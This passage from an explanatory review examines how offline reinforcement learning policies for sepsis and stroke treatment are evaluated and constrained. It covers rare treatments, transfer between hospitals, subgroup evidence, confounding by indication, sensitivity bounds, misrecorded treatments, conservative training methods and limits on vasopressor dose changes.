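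The team also compared 50 policies on each of 50 simulated datasets. Of the comparisons in which at least one policy used rare treatments, they could settle 6.6% without the assumption and 46.3% with it. Half of the additional results no longer held if rare treatments had just 9% of their largest possible benefit. For unrestricted BCQ, a tenth of the largest possible benefit would raise survival by only 0.4 percentage points.

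Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on why a treatment is rare. If doctors avoid a dose because it harms patients, the assumption holds. It can fail if the treatment is new, or if doctors reserved it for unusual patients who needed it. Researchers also hope, among other things, that RL will discover rarely used treatments that improve on current practice, but the assumption rules these out.

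Alif and colleagues tested the method in simulators, where they knew the true values. In a sepsis simulator, all 152,237 settled comparisons were correct, including the 41,907 that relied on the assumption. In an artificial environment that they designed to make rare treatments beneficial, 2,342 of the 3,459 comparisons that relied on the assumption were wrong.

Those tests used exact probabilities for the common treatments, but a real benchmark has to estimate them from patient records. When the team estimated them from simulated records, about one in ten of the settled comparisons was wrong. The benchmark counts a treatment as common once it appears 21 times in a state. If 78% of 21 patients survive, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. When the team calculated intervals that fully allowed for this error, the intervals covered nearly the whole range of possible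 values, so no comparisons could be settled.

### Patients from other hospitals and other years

A dose can be common in the records as a whole and still be rare among patients like the one who needs treatment now. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from a single hospital in Boston, and patients with sepsis elsewhere can be quite different. *Clinical subtypes in critically ill patients with sepsis* compares the prevalence of four sepsis subtypes across cohorts. The "alpha" subtype made up 25% of patients in MIMIC-IV but 2% to 6% in three other cohorts, while the "gamma" subtype made up 27% in MIMIC-IV and 49% to 65% in the others. The exact shares are uncertain because subtypes are hard to assign, but a model trained on the Boston data would have relatively few examples of the patients who are most common elsewhere.

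Treatment also changes over time. MIMIC-III ends in 2012, and doctors have since moved towards using more vasopressor, according to *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment* (Carey, McInerney and colleagues, 2022). Many sepsis models recommend more vasopressor than the clinicians in these records gave, so today's doctors may already have made part of the suggested change. A policy that outperforms the clinicians in the records may therefore have no advantage over current ones.

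A few teams have tested this directly by training a policy on one set of hospitals and evaluating it on another. *Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model for optimizing haemodynamic treatment* (Roggeveen, El Hassouni and colleagues, 2020) took a sepsis policy trained on MIMIC and evaluated it on a database from Amsterdam. The policy scored higher than the doctors in off-policy evaluation on both databases, although the patients and the doctors' habits differed markedly between them.

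In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report a larger test, the OVISS study. They trained a rule for starting vasopressin, a second vasopressor, on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals who were already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first choice. They then tested the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

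| Test data | Patients | Hospitals | Clinicians started vasopressin | Rule recommended vasopressin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 3,056 | 1 | 48% | 87% |
| eICU | 910 | 208 | 20% | 89% |
| University of Pittsburgh | 6,251 | 18 | 24% | 87% |

The WIS estimate was 31 points higher for the rule than for the clinicians on the study's reward scale, with an interval from 15 to 52, and the results were consistent across the three datasets. After the team adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the rule. When they also adjusted for differences between hospitals and intensive care units in the Pittsburgh data, the reduction was 13%, and the interval just included no effect.

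The rule recommended vasopressin about equally often everywhere, while clinicians' use of it varied more than twofold. This consistency is only weak evidence that the rule adapts well to new hospitals, because a rule that recommends a drug for nearly everyone will look consistent anywhere. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule recommended it, only 14% got it in the hour the rule recommended. The eICU data contain about four patients per hospital, far too few to tell whether the rule would work at any one of them.

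*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* developed a CQL policy on 3,070 MIMIC-IV patients and tested it unchanged on 372 eICU patients. The eICU patients were sicker, with a median SOFA organ failure score of 9 compared with 6. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimated a higher value for the policy than for the clinicians in both datasets (1.94 vs. 1.84 in MIMIC-IV and 1.82 vs. 1.71 in eICU).

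These values look too high for the stated reward, which was +1 for survival and −1 for death. With the 38.6% mortality in the MIMIC-IV group, the clinicians' average return should be about 0.23. The team also tried a version with small bonuses for improvement, but even the largest possible bonus on all seven days would raise the average to less than 1.3. FQE also gave the eICU clinicians a lower value than the MIMIC-IV clinicians, although fewer of the eICU clinicians' patients died. If the evaluation method is wrong in both datasets, agreement between their results is weak evidence that the policy works in a new place.

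The policy also differed more from local practice at the new hospitals. On the first day, it recommended steroids for 55% of the MIMIC-IV patients, compared with the 63% who received them. In the eICU data, it recommended them for 22%, while 47% received them. The study excluded patients with no record of receiving steroids, so it had little or no evidence about patients who never received them.

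*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) took two models trained on MIMIC-III and tested them on the newer MIMIC-IV records. The study lowered the blood pressure values in patients' records, either alone or together with a faster heart rate and higher lactate, which are signs of worsening shock. One model, which had learned to copy clinicians' doses, responded almost identically to both changes on the old records, but on the new ones it gave less vasopressor when the additional signs of shock were present. The other model gave more vasopressor when they were present, on both sets of records.

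The response to shock comes from only one of the five training runs for each model, so it may not be typical. The two databases come from the same hospital and overlap in time, so a move to a different hospital could change the recommendations more. None of these studies tested a policy in a poor country, and *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* cautions that a model trained on American patients may perform differently where hospitals have fewer resources.

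### Sex, ethnicity, age and pregnancy

Patients with maternal sepsis, which develops during or after pregnancy, are rare even in large databases. Doctors disagree about whether it needs different treatment. Carey and colleagues, who studied the condition, report that British clinicians tend to use less vasopressor in pregnancy, probably because they fear harming the baby.

The team rebuilt a published sepsis model and found 74 patients in MIMIC-III with pregnancy-related diagnoses. They compared them with 370 other patients of the same sex and similar age. Both groups had almost the same initial SOFA scores, and about 30% of each group died. Clinicians gave slightly more vasopressor to the comparison group, while the model's recommendations for the two groups were more alike than the clinicians' treatment.

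They also tried to find out which measurements the model relied on. White blood cell counts, for example, are normally higher in pregnancy, so a model that relied heavily on them might misjudge pregnant patients. But the ranking of measurements changed so much across ten training runs that the team concluded the method was not useful here.

Carey and colleagues argue that similar treatment is the safest and fairest default while doctors have no agreed alternative, and interpret the result as a sign that the model is safe and fair for these patients. They also say that 74 patients are too few for a strong conclusion. The model recommended broadly similar doses for the two groups, but the comparison doesn't show that those doses were right for either group, because nobody received them on the model's advice. If pregnant patients need less of a drug, giving everyone the same dose harms them.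 And if a model's state doesn't include pregnancy, the model must recommend the same dose for a pregnant patient as for any other patient with the same measurements, so similar doses are to be expected.

The small group also makes differences in outcomes hard to detect. With groups of 74 and 370 patients and mortality of around 30%, death rates would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for a 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. If the 74 patients were spread evenly over the usual 25 dose combinations, there would be about three patients per combination at any one decision.

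Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their vasopressin rule's recommendations and estimated results by sex, race and age, and found no significant differences. This is more reassuring for men and women, with thousands of each in the test data, than for smaller groups. The eICU data included only 86 Black patients. The study also combined Asian, Hispanic, Native American and several other groups with patients of unknown race, so a problem affecting one of these groups could easily go unnoticed.

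Dividing patients by how ill they are also matters, because Lu and colleagues found that their models overtreated mild cases and undertreated severe ones. The groups can overlap, so a model might do well for women overall and for older patients overall but badly for older women.

### A new policy leads to new patient states

The records show the states that patients reached under their clinicians' treatment. If a policy chooses different treatments, patients will reach other states, and the records may contain little evidence about what to do next in those states.

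Suppose 10,000 past patients were in the same early state, and clinicians gave 500 of them vasopressin. Half of those 500 then reached a stable state on a low dose. The policy recommends stopping all fluids in that state, but clinicians did so for only 10 of the 250 patients. If a hospital followed the policy with another 10,000 patients in the early state, all of them would get vasopressin and about 5,000 would reach the stable state. The recommendation to stop fluids for those 5,000 would depend on the outcomes of ten patients.

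The team needs to count the evidence in the states that patients would reach under the new policy. Counting how often each treatment appears in the records would make this problem look minor, because the stable state accounts for only 2.5% of past patients. One measure that does cover the states patients would reach is the chance of at least one rare treatment during a stay, which Alif and colleagues calculated for each policy. That chance was 48% for the clinicians' policy, even though most of their individual choices were common ones.

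### Checks a team can run

A team that checks how often each recommended treatment occurs in comparable records should count patients as well as decisions. One person who stays on the same dose for three days adds 18 four-hour decisions but only one outcome. If the model doesn't sort patients into a fixed number of states, the team can measure how closely each recommendation resembles the records. Wanjari does this by averaging the distance to the ten nearest combinations of patient state and treatment.

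Alif and colleagues recommend reporting for every policy both bounds, the wider upper bound that needs no assumption, and the chance of a rare treatment during a stay. They also recommend stating which comparisons depend on the assumption of no hidden benefit, publishing the counts where privacy rules allow, and estimating errors in the common treatments separately.

Results for each patient group should include the number of patients, the effective sample size, an interval and the doses the policy recommends. A group of 86 patients that just meets the 10% rule of thumb has an effective sample size of about nine, which is too small to establish that a policy is safe for that group. Finding no significant difference between two groups is weak evidence that they fare equally well. The team should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check whether the interval rules it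 out.

To test how well a policy transfers, the team should keep whole hospitals out of training. If it divides patients at random, the same doctors' habits and recording practices appear in both the training and the test data. It should also train on earlier years and test on later ones, with no patients in both sets. It should estimate clinicians' behaviour separately for each hospital and period, because importance weights calculated from another hospital's habits will be wrong. If the policy favours a treatment that local clinicians almost never gave to similar patients, the model should withhold the recommendation until the team has better evidence.

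## What goes wrong when the data do not record why clinicians acted?

Doctors give strong treatments to the patients who worry them most. If the records leave out what worried them, such as a patient's grey skin or a relative's account of the past week, a model can only learn that treated patients died more often. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*. The reason for the treatment also affects the outcome, and when that reason is not recorded, its effect is wrongly attributed to the treatment.

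### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Among 1,000 hypothetical patients, half are severely ill and half are mildly ill. A drug lowers mortality by a fifth in both groups. Doctors give it to 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the mildly ill ones.

| Illness | Patients given the drug | Deaths | Patients not given it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
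| Mild | 100 | 8 (8%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 168 (33.6%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The drug saves lives in both groups, yet overall mortality is nearly twice as high among the patients who got it. A model whose state includes severity would compare patients who were similarly ill. Without severity, it would learn from the bottom row and recommend against the drug for every patient. Off-policy evaluation on the same records would then predict that mortality will fall from the actual 25.8% to 18%, but in a hospital that followed this advice, it would rise to 30%.

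More records of the same kind don't help. The drug's apparent harm is 15.6 percentage points with either 1,000 or 100,000 patients, and only the margin of error shrinks, from about 5 points to about 0.5. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, call such estimates "precisely inaccurate".

Conservative training methods don't help either. They discourage rare treatments, but no treatment is rare here, since 500 patients received each option. Zhao notes that CQL and IQL reduce extrapolation but can't recover an effect that the data don't identify. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for CQL, and adds that extra data from a skilled decision-maker doesn't solve the problem if the hidden factors remain unrecorded.

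### The assumption behind the usual methods

The problem disappears if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. This assumption is called *sequential ignorability*. It requires that, at every decision, among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how each patient would have fared under each option.

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, consider the assumption almost always false when nobody knows the rule behind past decisions. Clinicians act on what they see and what patients tell them, and little of that reaches the database. Emergency patients often arrive with no previous record at the hospital. Undiagnosed heart failure, for example, can delay the recognition of sepsis, and therefore the first antibiotics, and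 also makes death more likely. A decision to stop treating a dying patient may go unrecorded too. Recording every relevant variable can be expensive or impossible (*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, 2026).

The bias can grow with every decision. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which treatment has no effect. Half of the patients will survive whatever anyone does, and the other half will die. Doctors have some idea who will survive, and at each decision they treat the future survivors with probability 2/3 and the others with probability 1/3. With one decision, 67% of the treated patients survive. With five, 97% of those treated every time survive, compared with 3% of those never treated. Even with unlimited data, off-policy evaluation would estimate that nearly all patients would survive if always treated.

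Sometimes the training records contain the reason for a clinician's action, but the finished tool can't use it. For instance, a hospital might exclude socioeconomic data from the tool's inputs to prevent discrimination. Developers often drop such a variable from the whole analysis. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) shows that this biases the evaluation. The policy's action probabilities can't depend on the variable, but the clinicians' probabilities did, so the denominator of the importance ratio must still account for it.

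For the invented patients, an evaluator can estimate how many would die if everyone got the drug by dividing the 160 deaths among treated severe cases by 0.8 and the 8 among treated mild cases by 0.2. This gives the correct total of 240 deaths per 1,000 patients. An evaluator who ignores severity divides all 168 deaths by 0.5 and gets 336.

### The stroke registry study

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, by Kihun Rhee of the medical AI company JLK, describes an apparent benefit that disappeared under further analysis. The data come from a registry of 129,033 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018, because including earlier patients could have made a change in practice look like an effect of treatment.

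Each patient had two treatment decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge. Five of the six options included one or more drugs that prevent clots, in some cases with a statin to lower cholesterol. The sixth included no clot-preventing drug. The outcome was the patient's score after three months on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

Rhee first used the same reward to compare five families of algorithms: CQL, BCQ, IQL, behavioural cloning and the decision transformer, which predicts treatments as a sequence. None did better than the doctors, and IQL did slightly worse. Rhee designed 14 rewards in all, but tested removing prognosis only with CQL, so the main result concerns one algorithm.

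The standard reward was the negative of the Rankin score divided by 6, with an extra penalty of 0.3 for death and a bonus of 0.1 for a score of 0 or 1. Another version added a penalty for deterioration within the first 72 hours. A third used the score after one year instead. Rhee also tested versions of each reward without the part of the outcome that was predictable on admission. The gains in the table are fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimates of the policy's advantage over the doctors.

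| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 | 0.048 |
| With early-deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Standard, prognosis removed | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 | 0.132 |
| With penalty, prognosis removed from the final outcome only | −0.0065 | −0.011 to −0.002 | – |
| With penalty, prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 | 0.291 |
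| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 | 0.001 |
| One-year outcome, prognosis removed | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 | 0.843 |

All these gains are tiny. One point on the Rankin scale corresponds to 0.167, so a gain of 0.0101 is about 0.06 of a point. The p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because each comes from 15 training runs on overlapping sets of the same patients. Still, a team that stopped at the second row could have reported a highly significant improvement over doctors.

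### How a reward carries confounding

Rhee trained a separate model to predict patients' disability scores three months after a stroke from 743 variables known on admission, none of them a treatment in the study. The model explained 70% of the variation, so the standard reward mostly measures how ill patients were when they arrived rather than the effect of the drugs. Since sicker patients also got different drugs, a policy that favours the drugs given to less ill patients can get credit for those patients' better recovery. Rhee calls this *reward-embedded confounding*.

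The remedy was to reward the difference between the predicted and actual scores. Suppose one patient has a predicted score of 4 and an actual score of 3, and another has a predicted and actual score of 1. The standard reward is −0.5 for the first patient and about −0.07 for the second. Removing prognosis changes the reward to +0.167 for the first patient, who did better than expected, and 0 for the second.

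In theory, this change shouldn't affect the comparison. The policy and the doctors start with the same patients, so removing each patient's predicted outcome shifts both values by the same amount. The gap did change, which suggests that the value model hadn't fully adjusted for prognosis. A likely cause is that the reinforcement learning state held only 421 variables and left out some that the prediction model included, such as stroke subtype, which is related to both treatment and recovery.

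Some of the change may have other causes, because Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, and the three-month version without prognosis also lost the penalty for death and the bonus for a good recovery. The one-year rewards had neither term, so they give a cleaner comparison, and the gain vanished in that comparison. The negative result in the fourth row is harder to explain by confounding alone. It shows that even the direction of the estimate depended on how Rhee treated each part of the reward.

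### Why the E-value gave no warning

A standard check for hidden confounding is the *E-value*. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, define it as the minimum strength of association, as a risk ratio, that an unmeasured confounder would need with both treatment and outcome to explain the result away. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is:

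E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the invented data, the drug's apparent risk ratio is 33.6 / 18, or 1.87, and the E-value is about 3.1. Severe illness is four times as common among treated patients as among untreated patients, and it raises mortality fivefold. Both ratios exceed 3.1, so severity is strong enough to explain the drug's apparent harm.

Rhee reports an E-value of 18.37 for the reward with the early-deterioration penalty, so hardly any plausible hidden cause would be strong enough to explain away the result. According to Rhee, this did not rule out a problem with baseline severity, because E-values concern causes missing from the data, and baseline severity was in the data and entered through the reward.

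A simpler reason to distrust Rhee's E-value is that it rises with statistical precision, even if the gain and the confounding stay the same. E-values need a risk ratio, which Rhee obtained by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential. Counting the training runs as 3, 5 or 15 independent estimates gives E-values of 18, 36 or 302. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard.

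*Intervention–analog association between traditional Chinese medicine syndrome load and lipid/C-reactive protein biomarkers* uses a more common conversion for continuous outcomes, RR ≈ exp(0.91 × d), where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. The Rankin scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so a gain of 0.06 points gives an E-value of roughly 1.2. By that measure, a very weak hidden cause could have produced the whole effect, and the check would have indicated a problem.

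### Raw Q-values and the six-step checklist

The positive estimates at least came from FQE rather than from the policies' own Q-values, which were 5 to 131 times as large because Q-learning takes the maximum over actions. Uneven data across treatments probably widened the gap. Doctors chose the most common treatment 35 times as often as the rarest, and the policy often recommended an anticoagulant alone, which only 2.5% of patients had received.

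Rhee suggests that published gains of 0.10 to 0.32 based on raw Q-values might shrink to between 0.001 and 0.003 under FQE, but calls this speculative. The estimate assumes a ratio of raw Q-value gains to FQE gains that is roughly the largest in the study. According to Rhee's table, the three well-known papers that Rhee criticises, including the AI Clinician paper, also used weighted importance sampling or matching.

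The study ends with a checklist for anyone who finds that a policy beats clinicians:

1. Report FQE, and don't rely on raw Q-values if they are at least twice as large.
2. Use importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients.
3. Calculate an E-value for unmeasured confounding, but don't treat a high one as sufficient.
4. Repeat the evaluation with baseline prognosis removed from the reward, after checking that the prediction model is accurate and contains no treatments.
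5. Test the conclusion with methods that don't use reinforcement learning.
6. Check whether results hold across subgroups and hospitals, and treat any differences as ideas for a trial.

None of the three papers reports FQE or steps 4 to 6. Rhee derived the list from this one registry, and nobody has tested whether it separates good policies from bad ones elsewhere. The fourth step is the most useful addition to earlier advice because it takes little extra data and can expose a gain that depends on prognosis. The reliability of the third step depends on the conversion it uses.

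### Does removing prognosis also remove real benefit?

If doctors' choices are predictable from a patient's condition on admission, a model that predicts the outcome from that condition will include part of the treatment's effect in its prediction. Subtracting the prediction could then hide a real improvement.

Rhee estimates this loss in two ways. From how predictable statin prescriptions were, Rhee calculates a loss of at most 27%. Rhee also added artificial treatment effects of known size to simulated outcomes, and the procedure reduced them by 24% to 26%. A 27% loss would reduce the standard gain from 0.0069 to about 0.0050, but the actual figure was 0.0033. Correcting 0.0033 upwards for the loss gives 0.0045. Rhee takes one Rankin point as the smallest difference that matters to patients, and the corrected gain is less than 3% of that.

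These estimates make it unlikely that the adjustment hid a large benefit. But they cover only statins, not all six treatment options, and assume that the drug helps everyone equally. The study also couldn't rule out true gains below about 0.006.

The checks without reinforcement learning gave similar results. Rhee trained one outcome model on patients who got statins and another on those who didn't, then compared their predictions. Removing prognosis reduced the apparent benefit of statins by 75%, and by 90% among the 9,900 patients for whom either choice was reasonably likely, leaving a small benefit. This check isn't fully independent, since it used the same prognosis model.

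Another analysis measured new strokes directly in 32,583 patients and found no significant reduction in ischaemic strokes, which are caused by a blocked vessel, from any of the treatments compared. It also contains a typical example of confounding by indication. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, those on anticoagulants had more recurrent strokes of any kind, even after adjustment, although guidelines recommend anticoagulants for these patients. Rhee attributes the result to the treated patients' more severe first strokes and to the small size of the untreated group (527 people).

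Rhee also tried to use differences between hospitals as a natural experiment, since some prescribed anticoagulants more readily than others. That would have worked only if the hospitals were otherwise alike, but their patients or practices differed in 10 of 28 checks.

The near-zero result may be specific to this setting. More than 80% of the patients with atrial fibrillation already received anticoagulants, which left little to improve. 98.3% of the state variables were practically identical at both decisions, so the task hardly required planning ahead. In sepsis, where a patient's condition changes by the hour, confounding could be larger or smaller.

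### Putting limits on hidden causes

Evaluators can't measure an unrecorded cause, but they can work out how strong it would have to be to overturn a result. They set a limit on its influence and calculate the range of policy values compatible with that limit. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting the estimate if the range is narrow and collecting more data if it is wide. But a narrow range is reassuring only if the limit is realistic.

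Namkoong and colleagues express the limit as a number, Γ (gamma). It is the largest factor by which the odds of receiving one treatment instead of another can differ between two patients with identical records. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the example of the useless treatment, the odds were 2 to 1 for future survivors and 1 to 2 for the others, so Γ was 4. For the invented drug, Γ would be 16 if severity were missing from the records.

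If the hidden cause affects only one decision, the evaluator can calculate a crude lower bound on a policy's value by dividing every positive weighted return by Γ and multiplying every negative one by Γ. For example, if survivors contribute +0.8 to the value and deaths contribute −0.2, the total is +0.6. With Γ = 2, the lower bound is 0.4 − 0.4, or zero.

This bound is too pessimistic because it lets every death count double while every survivor counts half. A real hidden cause only shifts weight between patients, so their total weight must stay the same. Namkoong and colleagues use this restriction to derive a tighter bound.

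They tested it in a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions, where a hidden factor influenced only whether doctors gave antibiotics at the start. Giving antibiotics was in fact better, but ordinary off-policy evaluation overestimated the benefit. With data generated at Γ = 5, the tighter bound still showed that antibiotics were better for assumed values of Γ up to 5.6, while the crude bound stopped being informative at Γ = 1.75. In another simulation, of speech therapy for autistic children, ordinary evaluation ranked the worse of two policies higher, and the tighter bound showed that confounding at Γ = 2 could explain its apparent advantage.

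To use the method, evaluators must know which single decision the hidden cause affected, and they need expert judgement to choose Γ because it can't be estimated from the data. The assumption that only one decision was affected fits a first dose of antibiotics much better than three days of intensive care, where doctors rely on bedside impressions every time they adjust fluids and vasopressors. If hidden causes affect every decision, even a small Γ can make the range too wide to use. The method also relies on importance weights, and Namkoong and colleagues found that estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps.

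Developers can use the same idea in training. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) choose the policy with the best worst-case result within the limit. Others look for a *proxy*, a recorded variable that partly reflects the hidden one. In a simulated dosing task in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the best dose depended on a patient's unrecorded sensitivity to the drug. A policy that used a proxy for sensitivity beat the standard one, by a wider margin as the confounding became stronger. In a hospital, nobody could verify that the proxy reflected the hidden variable.

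### When the recorded treatment is wrong

Records can also be wrong about what clinicians did. An entry may be an order that nobody carried out, a dose charted hours late or a coding mistake. *Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) models the true treatment as hidden and the recorded one as a noisy copy of it.

The LURE estimator uses a patient's next measurements and outcome to infer which treatment the patient probably received. If the chart shows no fluid but these results look like those of patients who got some, LURE raises the probability that this patient got fluid too. It does this for every step, updates its models of treatment and response, and repeats the process until the probabilities settle. In simulations with 5% to 30% of treatments misrecorded, standard estimators were biased, while LURE's 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 98% of the time.

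Bian and colleagues then applied it to 500 MIMIC-III stays, with 20 decisions each, to compare three simple rules for giving intravenous fluids. The values are discounted sums of SOFA organ failure scores, so lower is better. Dividing a value by ten gives a rough average SOFA score.

| Rule | Standard doubly robust estimate (95% interval) | LURE estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Always give fluids | 66.3 (63.8 to 68.8) | 62.1 (60.2 to 64.0) |
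| Give fluids if SOFA is 3 or more | 66.9 (64.3 to 69.6) | 65.9 (64.3 to 67.5) |
| Never give fluids | 67.2 (62.4 to 71.9) | 68.6 (67.0 to 70.2) |

The standard estimator shows no clear difference between the rules, but LURE clearly favours giving fluids to everyone at every step, which could overload patients who already have too much fluid. The choice of estimator therefore determines whether the same 500 stays seem to support a potentially dangerous policy.

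There is good reason to doubt the LURE result, because the method assumes that a patient's SOFA score and next measurements are unrelated once the current state and true treatment are known. In sepsis, both get worse when the patient is sicker than the chart suggests. The algorithm could wrongly attribute this unrecorded difference in illness to an unrecorded difference in treatment. The method also assumes that doctors' true choices depended only on the recorded state, so it does not protect against confounding by indication.

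The study did not independently measure how often the fluid records were wrong. A hospital could do so by comparing a sample of charts with its infusion pump logs. If the two nearly always agree, there is little reason to prefer LURE's answer.

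## Which training methods and limits keep a policy away from harmful actions?

Developers can discourage the model from recommending poorly supported treatments during training, limit how far a dose may change at once, cap the expected amount of harm, or block bad recommendations when clinicians use the model. These safeguards prevent different harms, and someone must choose the settings for each. None can correct an estimate of a treatment's effect that confounding has distorted.

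### Conservative training

Ordinary Q-learning tends to overvalue rare treatments, and BCQ counters this by removing them from the list of options. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give the rule for a fixed set of treatments:

π(s) = the treatment a with the highest Q(s, a) among those with G(a | s) / max G(a′ | s) > τ

G(a | s) is the estimated probability that clinicians choose treatment a in state s, and the maximum is the probability of their most common choice. The threshold τ lies between 0 and 1. The Q-learning update uses the same shortened list, so an excluded treatment can't inflate the values of earlier states either.

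CQL keeps every treatment on the list but adds a penalty to the error that training minimises. *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this form:

loss = ½ × mean of (Q(s, a) − target)² + α × (mean Q of the policy's treatments − mean Q of the clinicians' treatments)

The first part is the usual Q-learning error. The second part lowers the Q-values of treatments the policy favours and raises those of treatments in the records. The weight α sets the strength of this adjustment.

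Suppose that in some state clinicians give no vasopressor 70% of the time, a low dose 25% of the time and a high dose 5% of the time. Ordinary Q-learning values these options at 40, 50 and 70, but the 70 comes from a handful of patients. Clinicians choose the low dose 0.36 times as often as no vasopressor, and the high dose 0.07 times as often. For simplicity, suppose also that the first mean in the CQL penalty weights all three options equally. Each Q-value then falls by α × [1 / (3 × clinicians' share) − 1], or rises if that number is negative.

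| Method and setting | No vasopressor | Low dose | High dose | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 40 | 50 | 70 | High dose |
| BCQ, τ = 0.05 | 40 | 50 | 70 | High dose |
| BCQ, τ = 0.2 | 40 | 50 | excluded | Low dose |
| BCQ, τ = 0.5 | 40 | excluded | excluded | No vasopressor |
| CQL, α = 1 | 40.5 | 49.7 | 64.3 | High dose |
| CQL, α = 5 | 42.6 | 48.3 | 41.7 | Low dose |
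| CQL, α = 15 | 47.9 | 45.0 | −15.0 | No vasopressor |

As the setting gets stronger, both methods move from ordinary Q-learning toward imitating the clinicians' most common choice. With a weak setting, the policy still recommends the high dose even if it is dangerous, and with a strong one, it withholds a vasopressor even if these patients urgently need it. The strength of the safeguard is therefore another hyperparameter, and developers usually have only off-policy scores to help them choose it.

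BCQ's threshold also compares proportions rather than numbers of patients. If the records contain three patients in some state, and one got the high dose while two got another dose, the high dose's relative share is 0.5. The high dose would pass a threshold of 0.2 based on one patient's outcome, unless the model of clinicians' choices also uses data from similar states.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) explains that implicit Q-learning (IQL) never estimates the value of treatments missing from the records. It learns a value for each state from the treatments that patients in that state received. A setting called the expectile determines whether this value lies near the average of those treatments' Q-values or near the maximum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an expectile of 0.7 as a balance between using the best recorded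 treatments and being misled by noise.

In the vasopressor example, the average is 44. An expectile of 0.7 gives 46.7, 0.9 gives 51.4, and 0.99 gives 65.6, which is close to the doubtful estimate for the high dose. IQL can overvalue a treatment that only five patients received, because that treatment still appears in the records.

A second setting, β, shapes the final policy, according to *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025). IQL copies the recorded treatments but gives more weight to those with high Q-values, and β sets how much more. The policy gives the high dose 5% of the time at β = 0, the same rate as clinicians, and 42% of the time at β = 0.1.

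BCQ and CQL have mathematical guarantees, but these provide little assurance for patients. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) proves that a basic form of BCQ will outperform the policy behind the data if the same treatment in the same state always has the same result, which isn't true of patients. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, with a suitable α, CQL's estimate of a policy's value will not exceed the true value. However, the review *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that these estimates tend to be far too low. The value is also an average across patients, so even a pessimistic estimate doesn't protect the individuals who do badly.

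Fujimoto and colleagues tested their version of BCQ on Atari games, using 10 million recorded moves from a partly trained program that sometimes moved at random. Most standard algorithms did worse than that program. BCQ matched or beat the program without its random moves, and the team compares its behaviour to robust imitation. If the same holds in hospitals, conservative training may mostly remove clinicians' occasional lapses, a useful but modest gain.

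Conservative training doesn't guarantee that a policy's overall treatment will resemble clinicians' either. Sun and Tang tried eight BCQ thresholds with five random seeds each. Estimated values were close to the maximum when the effective sample size was small, and fell as it grew. Choosing the threshold by estimated value alone would therefore favour the policies with the least evidence, so they set a minimum effective sample size by hand. Even then, the selected policies' doses differed substantially from the clinicians'. For example, a policy that always picks the second most common dose passes most thresholds but treats patients quite differently from how clinicians do.

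### Limits on dose changes

A model that looks only at the patient's current state can recommend no vasopressor at one step and the maximum dose at the next. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds to minutes, so such changes affect patients quickly. A sudden drop in the dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden rise can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

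In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) checked for large jumps in vasopressor dose in a deep Q-learning model that they adapted from a published one. They counted how many of 2,160 MIMIC-III test patients would have had at least one jump between no vasopressor and the top dose level, in either direction. The top level has a median dose of 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and doctors usually call anything above 0.5 high.

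They then added the latest change in vasopressor dose to the patient state, and they added a penalty to the training loss whenever the recommended dose differed from the previous one by more than 0.75.

| | Clinicians | Original policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a maximum jump | 2.6% | 35% | 7.87% |
| Time on a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
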